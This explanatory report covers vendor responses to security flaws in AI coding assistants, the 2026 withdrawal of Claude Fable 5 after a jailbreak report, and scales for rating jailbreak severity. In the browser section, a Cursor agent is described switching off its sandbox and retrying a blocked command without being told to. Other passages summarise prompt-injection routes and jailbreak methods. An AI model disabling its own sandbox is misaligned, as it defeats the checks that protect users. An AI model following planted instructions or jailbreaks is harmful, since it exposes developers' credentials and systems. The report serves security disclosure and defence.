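AIR told the vendors about the flaw in June. Anthropic responded fastest, releasing a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 on 16 June. None of the nine release notes mentioned the flaw, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026). OpenAI listed its new check in the notes for Codex 0.146.0, and AIR confirmed on 12 August that the check worked.

GitHub says its site blocks the type of misleading name that the attack needs, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers counter that Copilot also accepts plugins stored on other sites. Help Net Security names Bitbucket as one that allows such names, and a company can also run its own Git server.

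Both statements can be true, since a developer whose plugins all come from GitHub is protected against this version of the attack, but Copilot itself doesn't check what it receives. The protection therefore depends on where the code is stored, and a company could enforce it by allowing plugins only from GitHub. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in the repository and doesn't limit this to code on GitHub. If Copilot compared the code it receives with the pinned version, that description would be true for every source, and the check seems unlikely to interfere with any legitimate use.

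Google told AIR on 4 August that it wouldn't fix the flaw in Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. It had moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Maintaining both products indefinitely would be expensive, but copies of Gemini CLI that remain on people's computers will keep the flaw.

Moving to the successor, Antigravity, also doesn't fully solve the problem. Antigravity has no plugin pinning to bypass, but users also lose the protection that pinning was supposed to give them. Unless Google controls plugin versions in some other way, an owner might be able to change a reviewed plugin without needing a bypass.

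### Browsers built into the assistant

Several code assistants now contain a small web browser so that an agent can preview a site it is building or read a page. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so it stops pages from running programs on the computer, prevents a local file from reading other files, and controls the address bar itself. Help Net Security reports that a Forever Security study, written up by its researcher Gal Weizman, found that vendors had loosened these rules to make the browser more useful to the agent.

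In Codex, VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a developer who clicked on one page in a malicious project could expose the rest of the disk, including login keys and cloud credentials. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its project folder, but the restriction didn't cover everything the page could start. Codex had no such restriction.

The Copilot flaw let a web page control the address that the browser displayed, so a fake login form could appear under GitHub's real address. The agent's list of open pages also showed the false address, so asking the agent to check wouldn't have helped.

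In Cursor, a web page could hide a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the user could approve it with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command in Forever's test, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't always work, and its success depended on the model. Even so, a sandbox is a weak defence against a misled agent if the agent can switch it off.

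Cursor fixed its flaw in three weeks but never answered the researchers. OpenAI didn't answer either, and the flaw in Codex was still unfixed on 29 October, three months after the report. A researcher waiting to publish therefore can't tell from a vendor's silence whether a fix is coming. A two-line reply with an expected repair date would take the vendor very little effort.

GitHub fixed Copilot before Forever had even filed its report, perhaps because its own staff or another researcher had found the problem.

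Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports, saying that the developer had trusted the project. But Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. The published account doesn't explain the difference. Noma may have supplied better evidence, or a different person may have reviewed its report. Help Net Security listed only Codex and VS Code as still vulnerable in late October, which suggests that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Desktop by then. If so, its refusal of Forever's report reflected one reviewer's judgment more than a settled policy, and researchers who get such a refusal have good reason to appeal.

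Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* describes a similar spread of responses to its reports on flaws that let planted text run code in products including Cursor's command-line tool, Amazon's Kiro, the Codex desktop application and Gemini CLI. GitHub, which left Plugin4Shell unrepaired in Copilot, was the only vendor that Cymulate says examined and confirmed its report properly. Another vendor paid a bounty but gave the repair a low priority, and the rest closed the reports without much technical discussion.

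### Does trusting a folder settle the matter?

Most of these refusals relied on workspace trust. Microsoft used the same argument when it rejected Tenable's report about file names.

Vendors have good reasons not to accept every report that begins with a malicious project. A software project contains programs as well as text, so a developer who builds a stranger's project or runs its tests gives the stranger's code control of their account, whether or not an agent is involved. An attacker who already has that control gains little from a subtle fault in an approval prompt. The developer also knows things that the vendor doesn't, such as whether the project came from a colleague or an anonymous website. If vendors accepted all such reports, they would have to treat ordinary features, such as running a project's set-up script, as vulnerabilities.

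In February 2026, researchers objected that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI remember a trusted folder in every later session, according to Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. All three vendors closed the report without a fix. Antunovic accepts that the behaviour is intentional. Asking developers more often whether they trust a folder could make matters worse, because they would soon learn to dismiss a question that appeared every morning.

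But a folder's contents can change after the developer has trusted it. A shared project that was safe in January may receive a malicious change in June from a colleague's stolen account. The client could handle this by asking the developer again only when somebody changes a file that can start a program. Cursor's flaw with approved tools needed the same fix.

A vendor cannot cite the developer's consent as a defence when the client acts before asking for it. Hayes reports in *The Workspace Trap* that three research teams independently found that Amazon Q, Claude Code and Windsurf ran a project's configuration files before the developer had seen any prompt.

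GhostApproval is a harder case because the developer had both trusted the folder and approved the edit. But trusting a folder doesn't mean accepting everything its contents might do, or Claude Code would have no reason to ask before editing a file. The second prompt has to be accurate because the developer relies on it to decide. Somebody who approves a change to a project's settings hasn't agreed to change who can log in to the computer. Wiz similarly argues that informed consent requires accurate information.

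The client could instantly check every file name in every prompt. Anthropic could answer that a careful developer would have inspected the link. That is possible, but developers would then have to do every check by hand, and they use agents to avoid that kind of work.

Weizman objects to the first question, telling Help Net Security that a project the developer doesn't trust is unusable in these products, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". This is a particular problem for someone who wants help judging whether an unfamiliar project is safe. In VS Code, for example, the developer has to trust the project before the agent can inspect it.

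Weizman gives no figures for how often people accept without thinking, and the claim that the prompt gives "zero protection" is too strong, because a cautious developer can refuse or open the project on an isolated virtual machine. But when refusing means not using the product, acceptance is poor evidence that the developer has weighed the risk.

A fairer test might be whether the client violated a more specific guarantee given after the developer trusted the folder. It did in GhostApproval, where the prompt named one file and the client changed another. The browser flaws in VS Code and Claude Desktop also violated a guarantee, since both products were supposed to keep a local page inside its project folder. Remembering a developer's trust violated no guarantee, because the vendors never promised to ask again. Codex's browser is a less clear case because it had no folder restriction to violate,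 but people may reasonably expect something that looks like a browser to follow a browser's usual rules.

Microsoft applied something like this test when it accepted the report of the flaw that let Copilot Chat write outside the open folder. The browser flaw in VS Code lets a page read outside that folder. Reading is less destructive than writing, but stolen cloud credentials can do at least as much damage as an altered file. It is difficult to see why trust in the folder should excuse the browser flaw but not the Copilot Chat flaw.

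Three other vendors, Amazon, Google and Cursor, classified GhostApproval as a vulnerability. Their fixes show that an accurate prompt was practical, though their agreement doesn't prove the classification right.

### Removing the feature

Vendors can respond differently when the model itself can't be made reliable, as the CamoLeak case shows. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that a hidden comment in a proposed code change could mislead Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. When a developer asked about the change, Copilot could search the developer's private repositories and leak what it found through images in its answer.

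Displaying an image usually requires fetching it from a server, and the pattern of requests can leak information to anyone monitoring them. GitHub routes external images through its own service to prevent this, but Mayraz found a way to leak information through that service. In August 2025, GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images at all.

The fix closed the route by which the stolen information left, but hidden comments could still mislead Copilot. David C recommends this type of repair for prompt injection. It works however an attacker words the planted text, whereas a filter for suspicious images would have had to recognise each new variation.

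Removing a feature is reasonable when few people need it. Programmers can manage without images in a chat about code but not without file editing, which is why no vendor responded to GhostApproval by removing file editing. Removing images also blocks only one way for Copilot to contact outside servers. If Copilot later gains another, GitHub will have to examine it separately.

### Two days or seven months

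Cursor's response times have varied widely. In 2025 the security startup Cyata reported a flaw in how Cursor installed outside tools, which could let an attacker run commands on a developer's machine. Cursor patched the flaw, CVE-2025-64106 (severity score 8.8), within two days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025). Cursor later took three weeks to deal with a flaw in its built-in browser and 14 weeks to deal with GhostApproval.

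The git.exe flaw, reported in December 2025, was still unfixed about seven months later when the researchers published it. On Windows, git.exe is the program that editors run to read a project's history. A malicious project can include a file with the same name, so an editor has to make sure it runs the installed copy rather than the project's.

Severity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since running an attacker's program is about as serious as a client flaw can be. Cursor's rule against reports that depend on malicious material already in a project may explain more of it, since a planted program is such material. Under the promise test, however, the rule fits this case poorly, because opening a folder isn't a request to run the programs in it, and few developers would expect the editor's history feature to start one.

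Publishing the unrepaired flaw was defensible after seven months, which is longer than coordinated disclosure usually allows. Attackers can read the report too, but one might have found the flaw independently, and secrecy would have left developers unaware of the danger. Developers who know about the flaw can avoid opening unfamiliar projects in Cursor on Windows, or open them only in a virtual machine.

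Wiz and AIR also had to decide whether to publish while some products had no fix, and both did. In each case, at least one vendor had already released a fix that an attacker could have compared with the previous version to find the flaw. The first vendor to fix a shared flaw therefore puts some pressure on the others. A coordinator could help by getting the vendors to agree on a date, but this won't work with a vendor that doesn't reply.

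### From a released fix to a protected machine

A released fix still has to reach developers' machines. AWS handled this well for GhostApproval. The faulty component of Amazon Q updates itself unless the customer's network blocks the update, and AWS published a bulletin for customers whose networks block it.

According to Digital Matters, none of the four Plugin4Shell vendors had published an advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number. Many companies delay updates for testing unless they contain urgent security fixes. Such a company could have read the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179, found no mention of security, and put off the update. Anthropic may have said nothing in June to avoid drawing attention to a flaw that its competitors hadn't fixed. That would have been a good reason, but it no longer applied after AIR published the details in September.

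Sometimes the vulnerability is in how a project configures an agent rather than in the vendor's product. Novee Security showed that text planted in public GitHub issues could mislead automated agents built on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, and in some cases expose access tokens. The vendors issued fixes, but more than 100 public repositories had similar configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Developers often copy a working configuration from one project to another. The vendor can correct its own example, but each project's owner has to correct the copies and limit what the agent's token can do.

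### Why these cases can't give an average repair time

Averaging these dates would understate how long vendors take, because the average can include only finished repairs. For GhostApproval, the three clear repairs took 83, 85 and 98 days, an average of 89. That figure leaves out Augment and Windsurf, which were still unrepaired after 144 and 128 days. If both had released fixes on the day Wiz published, the average for the five would have been 108 days. If each had taken a year, it would have been 199.

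Vendor response times aren't directly comparable because sources record the start and end dates differently. Wiz gives the day of each report, AIR gives only the month, and SiliconANGLE counts from the discovery of the flaw. The end date may be the day of a release, the day a researcher tested it, or the day a CVE entry appeared.

Selection bias is the larger problem. Security companies publicise flaws that affect famous products, have memorable names or provoke an argument with the vendor. Flaws that vendors quietly fix within a week may never become public, which would make vendors look slower than they are. Reports that vendors reject may also stay private if the researcher gives up or has signed a confidentiality agreement, which would make vendors look more cooperative than they are. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

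A useful average would need every report a vendor received over some period, including the ones it rejected, with the dates of receipt, first reply and fix. Vendors and the platforms that run their bounty programmes already hold most of this information, and they could publish the totals without revealing any unfixed flaws.

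## Why did one jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every customer three days later. Amazon researchers had got the model to do security work that its safeguards were meant to block, and the US government responded with export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. The published evidence suggests the researchers' finding was minor. The government seems to have been at least as worried about the powerful model underneath Fable 5, and about who already had access to it.

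### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely without strong safeguards. It told the government several times about the planned launch, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

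Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was one of the partners with access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers tested the new Fable 5, found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. He did so that day and added that other companies' models were also a concern. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, but what they said is not public.

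On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. Anthropic's side says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat. It left the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed (Bloomberg, reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

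American users lost access even though the order didn't mention them. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered immigrants, visitors and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone.

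Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence, so the department didn't have to write a rule for the whole industry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to an AI model unprecedented.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon has never published its report. The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report to review, and in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it.

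The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it did, and they manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic's description is slightly different. It says Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions may refer to the same material, because a good test of a repair tries the attack and checks that it fails. The same script run on an unrepaired copy would demonstrate the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on these demonstrations. The article notes that security teams often use such demonstrations to understand and fix flaws.

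The safeguards had apparently responded more to the request's stated purpose than to the ability it required. Anthropic meant to allow repairs and to block many searches for flaws, but in this case the two tasks were nearly the same, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. A repair request can therefore produce much of what a security review would.

Anthropic then tried the report's examples on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Anthropic hasn't published the code or the models' answers. However, Moussouris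 also expected other leading models to find the same bugs.

This is good evidence that the examples in the report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because known and planted flaws can't show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code, and an attacker would want flaws that nobody else had found. If the safeguards had let a repair request through on such code, Fable 5 might have revealed flaws that weaker models would miss, and Anthropic classes that work as high-risk. A more informative test would have used flaws that only Mythos 5 had been able to find.

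### Should a narrow jailbreak cause a recall?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

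An administration official told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos, so it wasn't proposing to recall every model with a narrow jailbreak. That distinction is reasonable, since the same jailbreak matters more on a more dangerous model. But it justifies a recall only if the jailbreak gave access to the more dangerous abilities, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

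David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks also argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious when it lets people operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos made it harder for the company to dismiss a flaw in the safeguards.

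The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company before they acted. In practice, "fix or withdraw" probably meant "withdraw", because the fix took more than two weeks. Anthropic could have voluntarily paused Fable 5 while it investigated, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would have prevented the order.

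According to CyberScoop, the government also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. This is probably true, but it applies equally to the weaker models that produced the same results.

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, denied that the order was based on a phone call. Kessler said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Kessler also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order, and said that it didn't need such a review. The government has not released the evaluation.

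Officials may have had reasons other than the jailbreak report. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in its conversations with the White House about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 with access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

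These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, but they could explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is weak evidence of the risk from Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Worries about who had access to Mythos 5 would be a more natural reason to restrict it. The Amazon report may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. CyberScoop reports that Sacks denied any connection, while Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security concerns were driving the decision.

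Most of the outside experts quoted in the news coverage opposed the order. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris signed too, but she notes that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so their signatures show how much the profession values these tools but add little to her account of the report. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed the underlying powers for publicly accessible AI services.

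The case for caution came mainly from officials, though Amazon later made part of it. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, argued in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that defenders need a chance to protect their systems before adversaries get much better tools. Herzog called keeping adversaries from "deep vulnerability research" the most important aim of the safeguards. These arguments support strict limits on Fable 5, but Herzog didn't say whether the government was right to shut it down.

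### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the Commerce Department let the company restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of American organisations, but Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Among other things, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

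For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When a request gets through, Anthropic says the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no figure for requests that pursue the same goal in other words, which a determined attacker would try next.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own results would be more useful than this summary. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, weak safeguards are a less plausible justification for the order, though CAISI may have run the tests after the order was issued.

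Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's own comparison, had found the same flaws. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment might still get the flaws from that model. The new classifier can keep users from finding flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, which is worth doing if the technique would have worked on harder code. It offers much less protection against the behaviour Amazon demonstrated.

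Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor measured the effect in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* by running the June and July versions on the same benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed on its first attempt.

| Test | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, overall | About 65% | 54.8% |
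| – Connecting systems together | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| – Diagnosing faults from a running system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional-services work by agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the software engineering test, so Fable 5 lost about half its lead. Nearly all of the loss was in diagnosing faults. That fits Anthropic's description of the classifier, because looking for the cause of a failure can resemble looking for a security flaw. But Mercor doesn't report how many requests went to Opus 4.8, so other changes to the model could have contributed.

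Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restricted in coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The new classifier targets cybersecurity, so it probably did not cause the biology refusals, and Fable 5 already had separate limits on biology in June. Anthropic said it would work over the following weeks on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

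Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour, and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about the effect on defenders, at least if Mercor's figures reflect the classifier, but the first claim was too strong, since Anthropic did block the technique as reported. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and so have to do their defensive work with the restricted model. She also expects other American companies to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders. Amazon was more positive. Herzog wrote that its testers had helped improve the safeguards, and that Fable 5 now offered strong reasoning in most fields without giving adversaries significant new abilities.

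### The jailbreak that Anthropic said wasn't one

The same week that Amazon's researchers reported a bypass, shortly after the release, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what they said was the model's system prompt.

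Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had persuaded the model to keep answering after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and doesn't switch off the classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

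Pliny and Anthropic could both be right, because they define a jailbreak differently. Under the broad definition, a jailbreak is any way past a model's refusals, and Pliny's method qualifies if at least some of the answers came from Fable 5. Under Anthropic's stricter definition, the method must also produce dangerous help, and general information doesn't count. The leaked system prompt doesn't settle the question, because someone can extract a vendor's instructions without getting past its classifiers.

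Anthropic departed from the stricter definition in its 30 June post, where it described a category of "minor" jailbreaks that unblock only requests in the safety margin. It put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far in that category. Techzine noticed that Anthropic had also begun to replace "jailbreak" with the softer word "bypass".

The broad definition suits a researcher testing whether a model's refusals can be bypassed, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to withdraw a product, because almost any model would fail. CyberScoop reports that another researcher's claim, as well as Amazon's, had alarmed the administration. If that researcher was Pliny, a finding Anthropic didn't consider a jailbreak may have helped take its model offline. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a shared severity scale.

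### How the report reached the government

Amazon first told Anthropic privately, much as coordinated disclosure recommends. But Jassy was speaking to the White House two days after Fable 5's release, so Anthropic must have had very little time to respond. The exact date Amazon first contacted Anthropic isn't known.

A hosted model justifies a shorter deadline than a client, because the provider can fix it for everyone at once and customers can't protect themselves in the meantime. AWS, Google and Cursor took about three months to fix GhostApproval, which would be a long time to leave a dangerous bypass open in a hosted model. But 90 minutes is too short to reproduce a finding, train a classifier and check that it doesn't block ordinary work.

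Telling a government about a serious flaw isn't improper in itself. Amazon also sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it had its own customers to consider. It may not have started the conversation. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Jassy was responding to a request rather than bypassing Anthropic.

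More unusually, the finding went from a chief executive to a cabinet secretary. In ordinary software disclosure, a researcher who wants outside help can go to a technical coordinator such as CERT/CC. CAISI could have filled that role by running Amazon's examples on a few older models before the government acted. Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws, so a basic check need not have taken long.

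A coordinator could also have chosen the outside reviewer. Anthropic chose Moussouris, who was well qualified, but an unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement had made matters worse, as Kahn reports. Officials would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer selected by a neutral body. It also isn't clear whether Amazon had agreed to let Anthropic share its report.

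Coordinated disclosure normally ends in publication. This report stayed private, although the press described the technique within three days. One benefit of the suspension was that attackers couldn't use that description against Fable 5 while it was offline. But other companies and independent researchers still can't examine the evidence behind the order.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. It could also make them warier of outside testers, if one unpublished report can take a company's main product offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic has made such reports easier to send through a new HackerOne programme that accepts possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme gives independent researchers a proper channel, but Amazon already had one and the finding still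 reached the White House within days.

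## How is the severity of a jailbreak scored?

When the US government ordered Fable 5 offline in June 2026, there was no agreed way to rate the severity of the Amazon researchers' finding. Two draft scales have appeared since, one from Anthropic in July and one in November from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

Providers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to fix them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Software companies have been in a similar position for decades and use CVSS to rank the flaws in their products.

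### How CVSS scores a flaw in Copilot

Two flaws in Copilot, CVE-2025-62453 and CVE-2026-41109, have published CVSS scores of 5.0 (medium) and 8.8 (high).

In version 3.1 of CVSS, an assessor answers eight questions. Four are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether the victim has to do something. Three are about how much the attacker can then read, alter or shut down. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. If it doesn't, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

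Exploitability = 8.22 × position × complexity × account × victim's action

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − read) × (1 − alter) × (1 − shut down)]

Each answer has a fixed value. An attack over a network counts as 0.85, for example, and one that starts on the victim's machine as 0.55. Complete loss of control over reading, altering or shutting down counts as 0.56, and no loss counts as 0. Starting from one set of answers that gives 8.8, three changes are enough to bring the score down to 5.0:

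| Answers | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack over a network, no account needed, victim has to act, attacker can read, alter and shut down everything | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
| As above, but the attack starts on the victim's machine | 1.83 | 5.87 | 7.8 |
| As above, but the attacker can only alter things | 1.83 | 3.60 | 5.5 |
| As above, but the attacker also needs an ordinary account | 1.34 | 3.60 | 5.0 |

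Other answers can produce the same totals, so these rows illustrate the arithmetic and aren't the official answers for the two CVEs. The method suits this type of flaw because an engineer can answer every question by checking the client.

Suppose a user persuades Copilot to write ransomware. The user hasn't read, altered or shut down anything they weren't entitled to, so all three damage values are 0. The impact is therefore 0, which makes the whole CVSS score 0.

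An assessor could avoid this by counting the bypassed safeguard as something the attacker altered slightly. The score is then 4.3 for a simple attack over the network from an ordinary account. It would be the same if the user had only persuaded Copilot to tell a rude joke, because none of the questions is about what the model wrote. The damage when the ransomware later locks the hospital's systems doesn't count either, because it comes from a separate attack on a separate system.

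0DIN, the bounty programme backed by Mozilla, uses a jailbreak-specific formula to score severity from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* defines the score as a weighted sum of four measures: 25% for the share of vendors affected, 15% for the share of models affected, 30% for the share of forbidden subjects the technique works on and 30% for the quality of the answers. In its example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95.

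This score is a good measure of how widely a technique works but a poor measure of danger, because it leaves out what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on only one of those ten models would score 6.65, less than the example, even if no other model in the world could find a certain type of flaw.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), starts from what the attacker gains. Anthropic drafted it with partners in Project Glasswing and describes it as an early version. An assessor gives a jailbreak points on four axes:

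- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
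- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full points. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization, the first and third axes, are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, in attacking computers for the first and in handling language models for the third. A jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization if it took a specialist many attempts but then let the model find flaws that most professionals couldn't. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the knowledge to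 pick them out.

The total puts the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

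A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum band, which assessors may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others that are still unresolved.

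The second rule makes some sense when vendors do the scoring, because it removes their discretion to lower a bad result. But a vendor can still get a low score by assigning few points in the first place, particularly for capability gain.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, version 1.0, has the same four components under slightly different names. It groups the first two as severity and the other two as likelihood, and adds the results. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system before then.

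| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 to 4; the top score is for expert-level help with severe consequences | 0 to 3; the top score is for roughly what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | 0 for a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesigning the technique |
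| Ease of use | More points the less effort and skill with models it takes | 0 if an expert has to steer throughout; 3 if a novice can start a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 for months of specialist work or a confidential report; full points if public | 0 for heavy computing costs, special access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| No capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Left to ordinary policies and security ratings |
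| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic belongs to the Forum, but nobody has confirmed that it helped write the second.

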